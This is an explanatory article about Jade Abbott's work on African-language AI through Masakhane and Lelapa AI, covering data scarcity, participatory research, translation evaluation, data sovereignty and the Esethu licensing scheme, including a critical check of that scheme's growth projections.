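# Jade Abbott on responsible, community-built AI for African languages

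## Who Jade Abbott is and why AI serves African languages poorly

Jade Abbott is a South African machine learning engineer who builds translation and speech software for African languages. She co-founded Masakhane, a volunteer research community for African language technology, and Lelapa AI, a South African company where she is chief technology officer. Abbott argues that the people who speak a language should help build AI for it, and that they should earn money from the data they create and continue to benefit from it. She also argues that a model should be no larger than its task needs.

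Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, nearly a third of those in use today. For most of these languages, software for dictation, translation or conversation works badly or does not exist. Abbott has spent her career working on this problem, and most of her arguments are about it.

### From consultancy to company

Abbott earned two degrees in computer science at the University of Pretoria and started work as a software engineer during the second. In *Working AI*, an interview from her years at the Johannesburg consultancy Retro Rabbit, she traced her start in machine learning to the startup Kalido, which matched people with job opportunities. Kalido needed software that could connect a request for someone to make a website with a profile that mentioned JavaScript. Her team first counted a match whenever the same word appeared in both texts. This missed too many matches, so they moved to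 deep learning, though they had little data and very little literature to guide them. According to QCon London's speaker page, *Jade Abbott*, she has spent over a decade putting such systems into production for banks, non-governmental organisations and startups.

African languages were also a personal matter for Abbott, who said in TechCabal's *Lelapa AI's Jade Abbott is building AI that speaks African languages*, "I grew up without being able to speak our own languages." In 2017, according to MIT Technology Review, she presented a paper on machine translation at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine learning gathering for the whole continent. In *Benchmarking Neural Machine Translation for Southern African Languages*, Abbott and Laura Martinus (2019) trained translation models on public data for several of the region's languages. Earlier researchers had rarely shared their data or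 code, which made it hard for others to reproduce results or compare new models with old ones. Abbott and Martinus released their code and a common test set.

Masakhane, which means "we build together" in isiZulu, grew out of this work. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020), the community's own account, dates the founding to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, though QCon London gives 2017 and MIT Technology Review 2018. Kathleen Siminyu, one of the organisers, recalled on Practical AI's *AI in Africa* that Abbott and Martinus came to the 2019 meeting in Nairobi with a notebook, a document of ready-to-run code, that let almost anyone train a first translation model for their own language in an hour or two.

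Abbott co-founded Lelapa AI in 2022. In her April 2025 talk *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice* at QCon London, a software conference, she said that raising money for the research foundation had been so painful that a group of them started a company, because a company moved faster. Her co-founders included Pelonomi Moiloa, the chief executive, and several South African academics. In 2023 they released a trial version of Vulavula ("to talk" in Xitsonga), which transcribed speech in English, Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho.

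By September 2026 the company was selling Vulavula mainly to call centres in telecoms and finance. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* that the software transcribes calls in local languages and translates them into English, so that companies whose internal systems run in English can search and analyse them. This use is more mundane than schooling and health care, which Abbott usually gives as reasons for language technology, but businesses pay for it. She told TechCentral in 2024 that transcription and conversational products drew the most demand.

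### What makes a language low-resource

Engineers call a language low-resource when it has little data for training AI, such as digital text or recorded speech, however many people speak it. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) also includes shortages of language tools, models and researchers in its definition, and classifies 88% of African languages as "severely underrepresented" or worse.

The label has little to do with the number of speakers. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), which lists Abbott among its many authors, compares the size of various Wikipedias with the number of people who speak each language. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. The counts below are the paper's, from May 2020, and the last column divides one by the other.

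| Language | Wikipedia articles | Speakers | Articles per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,087,118 | 1,268,100,000 | about 4,800 |
| Afrikaans | 91,002 | 17,500,000 | about 5,200 |
| Yoruba | 32,572 | 39,800,000 | about 820 |
| Kiswahili | 59,038 | 98,300,000 | about 600 |
| Zulu | 2,219 | 27,800,000 | about 80 |
| Igbo | 1,487 | 27,000,000 | about 55 |
| Luo | 0 | 4,200,000 | 0 |

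Afrikaans and Zulu are both South African languages, and Zulu has more speakers, yet the Afrikaans Wikipedia was 41 times as large as the Zulu one. Estimates of the number of Zulu speakers vary widely, and Abbott's is 11 million in South Africa. Her figure raises the Zulu Wikipedia's ratio to only about 200 articles per million speakers, still far below that of Afrikaans. Article counts are a crude measure because a two-line stub counts as much as a long entry, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

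### Where the shortage comes from

Nekoto and colleagues argue that a shortage of data in a language reflects a shortage of resources in the society that speaks it. Much of their explanation is historical, and they cite the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o on authors who went to prison for writing novels in their own languages.

Schools also discouraged African languages. *What Will Be the Language of Our Digital Future?*, an essay in The Nation, recounts that even decades after Kenya's independence, a pupil caught speaking anything but English was given a round piece of wood, the "disc", and could expect punishment. Siminyu said on Practical AI that Kenyan parents still push their children towards English because it can get them a job in any office, while a mother tongue cannot. In a 2020 talk, AI4D's *Masakhane Machine Translation for Africa*, Abbott noted that most African states use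 English, French or Portuguese as official languages. Orife and colleagues link African languages' low standing to a lack of funding, since few bodies fund technology for a language that few people expect to become a main means of communication.

Another obstacle is that some people who would gladly write in their language have no suitable keyboard. When volunteers corrected machine translations into Igbo for Nekoto and colleagues, they had to find ways to type the accents and dots that Igbo spelling requires. The shortage of tools and text also perpetuates itself. In English or French, plentiful text led to good translation systems, which drew in more users, who produced more text. Speakers of Igbo or Luo find little to read online, so fewer of them read or write in the language there, and the amount of text stays small.

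The field also has few researchers in Africa. Of 2,695 author affiliations at its main conferences in a single year, five were African, or 0.19%. (Both of the 2020 Masakhane papers cite Andrew Caines for this count, but one dates it to 2018 and the other to 2019.) Few Africans get the chance to take a doctorate. Those who do research face visa refusals and expensive flights, and earlier work on their languages is often available only in closed journals or on paper. Abbott said in *Working AI* that reviewers also tell African authors their model will have no impact unless they run it on English too. Hardware is scarce as well. Until recently, by Abbott's count, only three data centres on the continent offered public access to GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

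The evidence on affiliations is a count, while the link between colonial schooling and the size of a dataset is a persuasive historical argument. Neither Masakhane paper measures how much each cause contributes, which matters for the remedy because a rich company could buy data if nothing else were missing. Nekoto and colleagues argue that money alone is not enough and that speakers have to be involved at every stage. Curators from outside a society, they write, often cannot find the sources or translators they need and cannot check what they collect, so faulty spellings and mismatched sentence pairs slip through.

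Abbott also blames the market. Companies decide which languages to support by how many people speak them and how much those people can spend, she said at QCon London, and most AI startups concentrate on five or six languages that reach perhaps half the world's population.

### How a model learns from examples

The shortage of data does so much harm because these systems learn from examples. A translation model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. At the start the numbers are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. Engineers feed in sentences that humans have already translated. After each batch, a training program measures how far the model's output is from the human translation and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can translate sentences it wasn't trained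 on. Speech recognition models learn the same way, from recordings paired with written transcripts. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, begin by learning to predict the next word in plain text, which requires no pairs but far more text.

A model can learn only from the patterns in its examples. Abbott said a translation system traditionally needed at least 100,000 sentence pairs. For many African languages, the only collection near that size was JW300, which researchers had gathered from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Its religious vocabulary carried over into translations. Siminyu remembered systems that kept replacing an ordinary word with "canon", which is common in religious text but rare in conversation.

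Large models with little isiZulu in their training data failed more spectacularly. Asked to count to ten in isiZulu, ChatGPT once answered "Ku-one, Ku-two, Ku-three", which are English numbers with a Zulu-looking prefix. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model in early 2023, translated a remark about helping people in an industry as one about skipping around and using plant material. Abbott still shows both examples, but she tells her audience that the counting error has since been fixed and that ChatGPT's isiZulu is now much better. The examples show how a lack of training data affects a model, not how well current models handle isiZulu.

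Fine-tuning is one way around the shortage. An engineer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set, for one language or one task. The model learns a good deal about how sentences work in the first stage, so it needs less text in the second. Abbott saw this effect when she worked as a consultant. She was about to give up on an older kind of network when Google released BERT, a model pre-trained on a large amount of text. Her fine-tuned version beat the old model by 10 percent and was in production about three weeks later.

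The method also works for African languages. Adelani, Alabi, Fan and colleagues, including Abbott, built a collection of translated news in 16 African languages and compared ways of adapting existing models to a new language or subject (*A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!*, 2022). Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model on a small amount of high-quality translation worked best. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026), which Abbott also co-authored, tested translation of science summaries into six African languages. After fine-tuning, an open translation model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 67.3 for single sentences on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, while the best closed model, GPT-5.4, averaged 68.3. On whole documents the closed models had a clearer lead, 48.3 to 44.0 for the best open one.

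Results like these support Abbott's belief in small, carefully made datasets more than they support her independence from large companies, because fine-tuning starts with a model that someone else had the data and computers to train.

### How much of the internet is English

Abbott often explains the shortage by citing English's share of the internet, though her figure has varied. She put it at 89% at QCon London, and a year earlier she had told TechCentral that it was "over 90%". Both figures are higher than the available counts. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technologies and languages that websites use, found English on 49.5% of sites with a known language on 10 September 2026. Its January figures since 2015, in *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), peak at 63.6%, in 2022.

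W3Techs counts sites rather than words, so an encyclopedia counts as much as a bakery's home page, and a count of words might give a different result. Some language models' training text may also be nine-tenths English, but Abbott's claim is about the internet rather than the text companies chose for training.

The lower figure somewhat weakens Abbott's argument. She describes AI as an averaging machine that reproduces one dominant view, that of English speakers, especially Americans. If half of all websites are in other languages, the web is less uniform than her description implies, and some of AI's uniformity must come from how developers select their data.

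Her case for African languages still holds because it never depended on English's share of the web. Swahili appears on less than 0.1% of sites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Swahili as content language* (2026), and so does Tswana, according to *Usage of Tswana as content language* (2026). Swahili has around 98 million speakers, so its share of sites would have to be more than ten times larger to match its speakers' share of the world's population. English has lost 14 percentage points since 2022, yet Swahili remains below 0.1%, so a more multilingual web does not by itself mean that African languages are well represented.

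### Three kinds of sustainability

At QCon London, Abbott combined these complaints into one demand, that AI should be environmentally, economically and culturally sustainable. Her environmental concerns are the electricity and water that models consume, including in the many training runs that fail, and the chips' minerals, some of which come from war zones. To her, economic sustainability means that people in the majority world, her preferred name for the Global South, can withstand global market shocks and cuts in foreign aid, which she thinks requires self-supporting businesses. She wants AI to be culturally sustainable because she believes each language holds its own way of thinking, which makes Africa's 2,000 languages worth keeping in use for the ideas people can form in them.

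## Research done by the people who speak the language

Masakhane responded to the shortage of data and researchers by turning speakers of African languages into researchers. Nekoto and colleagues described the method, participatory research, in their 2020 paper. In participatory research, people without formal research training help conduct the study, and everyone involved works out its questions and methods together, revising them along the way.

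The lowest level of participation in research is crowdsourcing, where participants only supply data. For example, a company might pay a thousand strangers to translate ten sentences each without telling them what the sentences are for. In what Nekoto and colleagues call "extreme citizen science", participants also define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results. Masakhane wanted its members involved at all of these stages.

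### Why speakers should fill every role

The argument starts from the jobs that translation research requires. Content creators write or record material in the language, and translators translate it. Curators choose what goes into a dataset and check it. Language technologists train the models, and evaluators judge the output. English and French have people to do all of these jobs, but for many African languages, some of the jobs are vacant or done by people who can't read the language.

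Curators who don't know the language let through mismatched sentence pairs, which technologists then use to train models. Evaluators who cannot read the language have only an automatic score to judge the results. Nekoto and colleagues give the example of a 2019 project in which Francisco Guzmán and others built test sets for Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto. The project had people in every job, but its curators and evaluators did not understand the languages.

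Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the people in each job should speak the language or come from a country where others speak it. Where that is impossible, those who know the language should at least teach those who don't. Nekoto and colleagues expected research organised this way to improve translation faster. The case for requiring this background is strongest for curators and evaluators, who can hardly work without knowing the language. It is weaker for technologists, since much of training a model is the same in any language, and Masakhane relied on foreign technologists as mentors.

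### How Masakhane worked

Masakhane found its first members at the Deep Learning Indaba, and others through meetups, universities, Twitter and the press. It set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. It also gave nobody a fixed role, so someone might join hoping to translate school materials, learn to train a model, and later tell writers what kinds of text the model still needed.

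Beginners followed tutorials on Google Colab, which provides computing power through a web browser, so they needed no expensive hardware. Members talked on Slack and met weekly by video. They voted on the agendas, and they published the notes so anyone who missed a few weeks could catch up. Foreign researchers taught machine learning, and in return African members introduced them to the languages and to people who might use the tools.

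Some of the resulting data would have been hard for an outsider to get. Nigerian members translated their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including religious stories and undergraduate theses. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist get translations that were officially public but hard to find in internal software.

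Within about a year the community had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with a test score for later researchers to improve on. Most of these models translated from English, into a total of 39 African languages. Contributors chose the languages they cared about, which is how Dendi, with 257,000 speakers, was included. More than ten participants published their own workshop papers. Thirty-seven members, many of them undergraduates, answered a voluntary survey, and 86.5% of them said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. Satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. According to MIT Technology Review, Masakhane had produced over 400 open-source models and 20 datasets by 2024.

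### BLEU and the volunteers' corrections

The 2020 study also asked speakers to check the translations. Researchers usually rely on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's output matches a human translation of the same text. A program counts what fraction of the output's words also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four fractions and lowers the result if the output is too short:

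BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The four fractions are p₁ to p₄. B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the human version. Otherwise, B is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the human version and c is the number in the output.

Suppose the human version is "Do you have a fever or a cough today" and the machine leaves out the second "a". The fractions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 3/5, B is 0.88, and the score is about 68. If the machine keeps the "a" but writes "cold" for "fever", the score is about 60. The wrong disease costs only eight points more than the missing article. (In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this.)

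Most of the Masakhane models were trained on JW300, the collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, and the automatic test used sentences from the same collection, favouring those that recur across many languages. To test the models on other material, Nekoto and colleagues had them translate a 39-item COVID-19 survey and parts of some TED talks. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 translations in nine languages in ten days, according to the paper's text, though its breakdown adds up to 747.

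Post-editing means correcting a machine's output until it is right. It produces a usable translation and also lets researchers measure quality, because they can calculate BLEU again with the corrected text as the human version. A high score then means the volunteer changed little.

| Language | Training sentence pairs | BLEU, religious test | BLEU against corrections, COVID-19 survey | BLEU against corrections, TED talks |
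|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | – | 7.90 |
| Hausa (two correctors for the survey) | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 and 26.56 | 20.42 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | 60.47 |

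Igbo and Yoruba make the clearest comparison. Their training sets differed by only 633 sentence pairs and their automatic scores by less than four points, so a health worker choosing by those numbers would have trusted both models about equally to translate the survey. The Yoruba translation was nearly ready to use, needing about 9 edits per 100 words, while the Igbo translation needed about 85, close to a rewrite.

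Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects. The training text mixed them, and so did the model's output, but the corrector had to choose one. If that is right, some of the 85 edits replaced wording that another Igbo speaker would have accepted. On the TED talks, though, the two languages needed almost the same amount of correction, 55 edits per 100 words for Igbo and 51 for Yoruba, so the large gap on the survey may have more to do with those 39 sentences than with the models in general.

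The study has too few evaluators to settle the matter. Volunteers corrected the survey in seven languages, one per language except for Hausa, which had two. The two Hausa correctors produced nearly identical averages but agreed only modestly about which sentences were worst (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). Igbo and Yoruba each had only one corrector, so a lenient Yoruba corrector or a strict Igbo one could account for part of the gap.

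The failure of the automatic test is much better established, because it does not depend on one pair of languages. Dendi scored 22 on religious text, but almost none of its survey translation survived correction. Nekoto and colleagues write that the religious test overestimated quality for every language except Yoruba, which is slightly too strong because Shona and Swahili also scored higher against the corrections. A corrected text starts out as the machine's own wording, which should raise the score against it, so the steep falls for Dendi, Pidgin and Luo are even stronger evidence that the test failed.

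### What the study could not test

Nekoto and colleagues presented the work as an experiment and judged it by the number and variety of participants, languages and publications. By that measure it succeeded, and it showed that a largely volunteer community could do this research across dozens of languages. But it had no comparison group, so it could not show that the community did better than, say, a small team with the money to hire professional translators in each language. A paid Igbo translator would also have spotted the bad survey translation. The study does support the narrower claim that someone who reads the language has to check the output.

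*Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) called Masakhane's success "unparalleled" but described the effort as driven by technologists, although these technologists also use what they build. It suggested that researchers talk with communities before setting their goals. An online group with many student members may have different priorities from a farmer who speaks the same language.

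### Who pays for participation

Much of this research depended on participants giving their time. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue that much of the participation in AI is work that people often do without consent, credit or pay. One of their examples is the web user who labels photographs to get past a security check. They warn of "participation-washing", where talk of involving a community covers up exploitation, and they want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and offer compensation.

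They do not discuss Masakhane, which meets some of their conditions easily. Its members joined knowingly, chose their own tasks and got credit. The 2020 paper lists its first author as ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which stands for the whole community. But members were not paid for the evaluation. Training, mentors and a publication may be a fair return for a student who hopes to become a researcher, but they are worth much less to a shopkeeper who speaks Fon. Relying on volunteers also affected the science. Nekoto and colleagues felt they could not tell unpaid people how many sentences to correct, so the TED samples ranged from 30 sentences in Luo to 120 in Hausa.

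Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People*, take Masakhane as a case study and raise a different objection. They praise the power its members had over the research, including the chance to object. But Masakhane publishes its data and models openly, and the companies with the most computing power are best placed to use them. Birhane and colleagues worry that those companies could profit from the volunteers' work and become the recognised authorities on African languages while speakers gain little. The paper also points out that any invitation to participate tends to miss the worst-off, such as people with little schooling or no spare time.

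### Abbott's case for a business

Abbott helped to start Lelapa AI because she was frustrated by how slowly grants arrived. Donors can also withdraw grants. When Abbott spoke at QCon London in April 2025, the United States had recently cut its foreign aid, and she said friends of hers were working in organisations that had lost funding. She said about 90% of African non-governmental organisations depend on international money. She wants donors to treat a grant as an investment in something that will eventually support itself.

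The cuts affected her own field. Cheney (2025), in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, reported that before the government dismantled it, the US aid agency had belonged to a group of donors funding AI for development. But a company can also lose its funding, since investors can withdraw just as donors can. In the same talk, Abbott said that Lelapa was near the end of its first round of investment and was raising the next. The business becomes independent of investors only when customers cover its costs.

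Speakers gain paid work. Abbott told Olimpiu Pop in *How to Build Effective LLMs* that Lelapa hires former call-centre agents and pays people to phone them, which gives the company recordings without using customers' private calls. Speakers also benefit from upkeep, because a company with paying customers has to keep its product working, whereas a volunteer may abandon a model after finishing a degree.

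Speakers lose some of their say over what gets built. Masakhane's members voted on their agendas and picked their own languages. Lelapa has to build what call centres, banks and investors will pay for, and a customer for Dendi seems unlikely. Abbott criticises technology companies for choosing languages by the number and wealth of their speakers, but her own company faces the same pressure. In September 2026, *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell outside the continent. Those sales may fund work on more African languages, or they may draw engineers away from them.

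The Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records a grant of $1 million over three years to the Huniki Federation, a cooperative of African language startups. The grant combines the two approaches, as the startups are to sell their services together but charity pays to get them started.

### The African Languages Hub

Since Abbott turned to business, Masakhane has attracted far more grant money. In February 2025 the Gates Foundation and other donors pledged $10 million for AI in African languages, and Masakhane was in talks to become the centre of the effort. A Gates official told Cheney that covering about 40 languages would cost $50 million over four years.

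The result was the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which works under the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kenya. Kathleen Siminyu chairs the foundation's board, and Chenai Chair, who used to work on African language data at Mozilla, runs the Hub with a professional staff. The Hub aims to provide useful AI tools to a billion Africans by 2029. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months, and Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* announces another $3 million from its charity, Google.org.

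The Hub also awards grants. Its 2025 pilot drew 93 applications from 22 countries, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). In 2026 it started LINGUA Africa with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, offering each project up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, as iAfrica reported. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported that more than 800 applications came from 64 countries and that 26, or about 3%, received grants.

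Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* awarded grants to projects that customers probably won't pay for, including work on Tanzanian Sign Language and on Tjwao and Doma, two little-represented languages. Twenty-one of the 26 recipients are based in Africa, though one of those is the World Health Organization's office in Kenya. The other five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

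Masakhane began with volunteers voting on what to discuss. In LINGUA Africa, Google's charity and Microsoft helped choose which projects got money, and much of the data is to be open to anyone. Google also plans to work directly with the Hub on its own collection of African speech, according to Techpoint Africa's *Google is expanding WAXAL beyond 21 languages*. This is close to the situation Birhane and colleagues worried about, though it doesn't prove that companies have taken over the work.

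The Hub's director shares some of the concern. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, recalled that before the pandemic people laughed advocates of African language AI out of rooms. She advises people to "follow the money" behind the sudden interest, and she sees companies looking for new markets. She also describes communities in which younger people want to record their language and elders refuse. Chair thinks researchers have to respect a refusal, but she admits that she does not know who can give permission for a language. She also asks what happens to a dataset when its funding ends, which is another form of Abbott's objection to grants.

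### Paid translators in AfriScience-MT

For *AfriScience-MT*, the science translation study that Abbott co-wrote, Abdulmumin and colleagues paid professionals to translate into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu. They first planned to translate whole papers, but the translators found that this took up to ten times as long as translating ordinary text. Science communicators therefore wrote plain summaries of 250 to 350 words for each of 230 papers, and the translators worked from those summaries and the papers' abstracts.

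Many scientific terms had no equivalent in these languages, so the translators coined new ones. The resulting glossaries run from 130 entries in Hausa to 587 in Yoruba. The translators thus did more than crowdsourced workers do, since they helped decide how speakers of their languages will talk about science. But the roles were more fixed than in 2020, with separate specialists for summarising and translating.

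Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that data from the right field matters more than a model's size, though their figures support only part of this. For English to Hausa, their small model had a COMET score of 61.9 before fine-tuning, 62.8 after fine-tuning on the science translations, and 55.7 after fine-tuning on news. Across all six languages, in both directions, fine-tuning on science raised scores by an average of 1.4 points, so most of the model's performance came from its original training by Meta.

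People checked less of the machine output in this study than in its 2020 predecessor. Professional translators reviewed the dataset, but no speakers systematically judged what the models produced. Abdulmumin and colleagues relied on automatic scores, one of them tuned to human ratings of African-language translations, and on two language models as judges. Even the tuned score gave some credit to fluent sentences that did not match the source. The researchers noticed this only because scores on a simpler measure of matching letters fell sharply. They leave expert evaluation by speakers to future work.

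They also write that the translators received fair pay on terms agreed in advance, but as a single payment with no share in later benefits. Anyone, including a company, will be able to use the finished dataset.

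## Who owns language data and who profits from it

Abbott's objection to letting any company use African language data draws on the history of mining. Foreign companies dig up gold, platinum and cobalt in Africa, refine them elsewhere, build them into products and sell the products back. The companies that refine and manufacture take the largest markups, so the country with the mine earns little. In her QCon London talk, Abbott argued that data is the raw material of AI and that AI companies treat it as mining companies treat minerals, as something to find and take, which she calls data extraction. Some mineral-rich countries are now moving refining closer to the mine, and she wants people who speak African languages to do something similar with data.

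The weakest premise in Abbott's argument is that companies are taking African data. When an audience member asked whether creating data pays better than extracting it, she answered that Lelapa had no choice, because there was almost no African data online. If so, companies cannot have taken much of it yet. Her warning applies mostly to data that speakers have yet to produce, so the terms under which they produce it matter a lot.

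Abbott also says the comparison has a limit, because people can create data but not cobalt. Copying data also doesn't use it up. A company that copies a recording of isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages, doesn't take the language away from its speakers, but they may lose the chance to charge for the recording or to sell their own product before a richer competitor does.

### What data sovereignty means

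Data sovereignty is a community's or country's power to decide who may use its data, where the data is held and who profits. It overlaps with privacy, but privacy protects individuals. A company could remove every name from a set of recordings, get each speaker's consent and still keep all the profit abroad.

Storing data within a country doesn't guarantee local ownership, since a foreign company can own a server in Johannesburg and everything on it. A community exercises its sovereignty when it releases its data openly for anyone to use, but it can't later charge for uses it has already allowed.

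Abbott sometimes doesn't separate these ideas. Speaking to Pop, she raised data sovereignty while discussing Africa's shortage of GPUs, and cited Europe's GDPR, a privacy law, as a good example. The shortage affects data sovereignty because a company that can't find a GPU nearby has to send its data abroad to train a model. But Lelapa itself distributes a dataset through Hugging Face, an American company's website, and still sets the terms of use, so control doesn't always require local storage.

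### Acting out phone calls

Abbott's alternative to extraction is data creation, paying people to produce new data for a stated use. Her example is software that transcribes calls to a call centre in Johannesburg. The call centre probably has thousands of recordings but few transcripts, and privacy rules prevent Lelapa from training on the customers' conversations anyway.

Lelapa therefore sets up an imitation call centre, where its former agents answer the phones and paid callers follow guidelines on what to say. Because the company chooses the callers, it can match their ages to those of the real customers and include enough men and women for the software to work equally well for both. If the finished model makes mistakes on a small sample of a client's real calls, engineers work out what those calls have in common, such as background noise, then record or adapt more calls with the same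 features.

Abbott calls the result synthetic data, a term that usually refers to computer-generated text or audio, but here all the speech comes from people. She admits the method is expensive, and a paid caller pretending to have lost a bank card may not sound like someone who really has. Lelapa's check against real calls should catch some of these differences, though Abbott gave no figures for how well it works.

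### Ubuntu Punk

Abbott and her colleagues call the moral idea behind all this "Ubuntu Punk", and they have published a small magazine about it. Ubuntu is the African philosophy that people are who they are through other people. "Punk" comes from cyberpunk, a genre of science fiction in which technology is advanced and most people's lives are miserable. Abbott wants both advanced technology and good lives, and her premise is that a technology's value depends on its effect on others.

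The premise that technology should be judged by its effect on others rules out judging a model only by its owner's profit or its benchmark scores, but it doesn't determine which licence to choose. Someone who accepts it could reasonably give data away to everybody so that more people benefit.

### The Esethu licence

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), which Abbott co-wrote, sets out a more restrictive scheme, in which licence fees for a language dataset pay for more data. Anyone may use the data for research under a standard Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Companies have to ask for a separate commercial licence, which is free for African entities but not for others. The fees must go towards more data in the same language or, if the parties agree, another African language.

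For the scheme, Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it passes either of two tests. It must be registered and headquartered in an African country or, if it operates elsewhere, its largest shareholding must be African. In another passage they describe the second test as majority African ownership, which is stricter. A London company that is 40% African-owned, with two European investors holding 30% each, would meet the largest-shareholding requirement but not the majority one.

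A foreign-owned company with African headquarters is a harder case. Suppose an American technology firm registers a wholly owned subsidiary in Nairobi. The subsidiary passes the first test and pays nothing, although its profits go to the United States. A startup founded by Nigerians fails both tests if it has moved its headquarters to San Francisco and sold most of its shares to American investors. Rajab and colleagues allow case-by-case waivers for organisations with demonstrable ties to Africa, which would help the startup, but the published terms contain no comparable provision to stop the subsidiary. The licensor could refuse it, because the terms provide only that commercial use "may" be permitted, but that decision would rest on judgement rather than the two tests.

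### Ten hours of isiXhosa

Rajab and colleagues tried the scheme on a dataset of isiXhosa speech. The team paid eight native speakers, four men and four women, what the paper describes as a fair market rate to read aloud from a South African government magazine for a total of 10 hours. Most recorded themselves at home on laptops, and one used a phone. Some read numbers in English out of habit, so the team asked them to use isiXhosa.

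The researchers then used part of the recordings to fine-tune a speech recognition model from Meta. They measured the improvement with the word error rate, which compares a machine's transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "call the clinic before noon today" and the machine writes "call a clinic before today", it has replaced "the" with "a" and dropped "noon". Two errors in six words make a word error rate of 33%.

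Before fine-tuning, the best version of Meta's model had a word error rate of 35.6% on isiXhosa. The rate fell to 31.0% after ten passes through the new recordings, then rose slightly to 32.1% after fifteen. These rates sound worse than they are, because isiXhosa puts into one long word what English spreads over several, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Measured by letter, the error rate fell from 6.6% to 5.2%.

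The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, and the best of the three fine-tuned versions was chosen by its score on those same 40 minutes. All three beat the original model, so the recordings probably helped. The test doesn't show how much they would help with other speakers, or with people talking freely instead of reading from a magazine.

### From 10 hours to 893

Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could pay for the dataset to grow from 10 hours of recordings to 893 within a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of what the original dataset cost to create and grow by 20% each quarter, and that all of the money goes into new recordings.

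These inputs produce nothing like 893 hours. Each quarter has three monthly payments, so the year's income as a share of the original cost is

3 × 1% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³) ≈ 16%

If an hour of speech costs the same as before, 16% of the cost of 10 hours would pay for 1.6 more, and the dataset would end the year at 11.6 hours. If the fees rose in line with the size of the dataset, they would add only about another tenth of an hour.

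The first 10 hours may have included one-off expenses such as lawyers, so cheaper recording afterwards could explain part of the difference, but not most of it. When Wanzare, Amol and colleagues built a dataset of five Kenyan languages (*AfriVoices-KE*, 2026), they paid speakers about $16 and transcribers about $38 an hour. At those rates, 883 more hours would cost roughly $48,000 in pay alone. The projected fees would cover that only if the first 10 hours of isiXhosa had cost nearly $300,000.

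The paper also describes the growth as "approximately 50-fold", but an increase from 10 hours to 893 is 89-fold. Either the calculation contains an error or it depends on an unstated assumption, such as many more buyers. Rajab and colleagues first posted these figures in February 2025, and the version published that July repeats them.

In her talk that April, Abbott described the paper's projection as if it had already happened. She said that after a couple of months "we're able to hire a full-time transcriber", and that they had captured 100 voices. The paper, published only two months earlier, presents both as milestones in a forecast. A year after the talk, Lelapa AI's Hugging Face page for the dataset, *Dataset Card for Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)*, still listed 10 hours and eight speakers, with 18 downloads in the previous month. Neither that page nor the company's announcement,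 *A Global First* (Shikwambane, 2025), reports any licence income. Companies arrange commercial licences separately, so the download count doesn't rule out a sale, but there is no public evidence of one.

### Who owns the recordings

Rajab and colleagues' appendices show that speakers permanently assign their recordings to the dataset's creators, although the researchers also write that ownership of the data stays with the communities who speak the language. Speakers keep their moral rights, which usually include the right to be credited, and they can use South Africa's privacy law to ask for corrections or limits on use, but they do not get a share of the fees.

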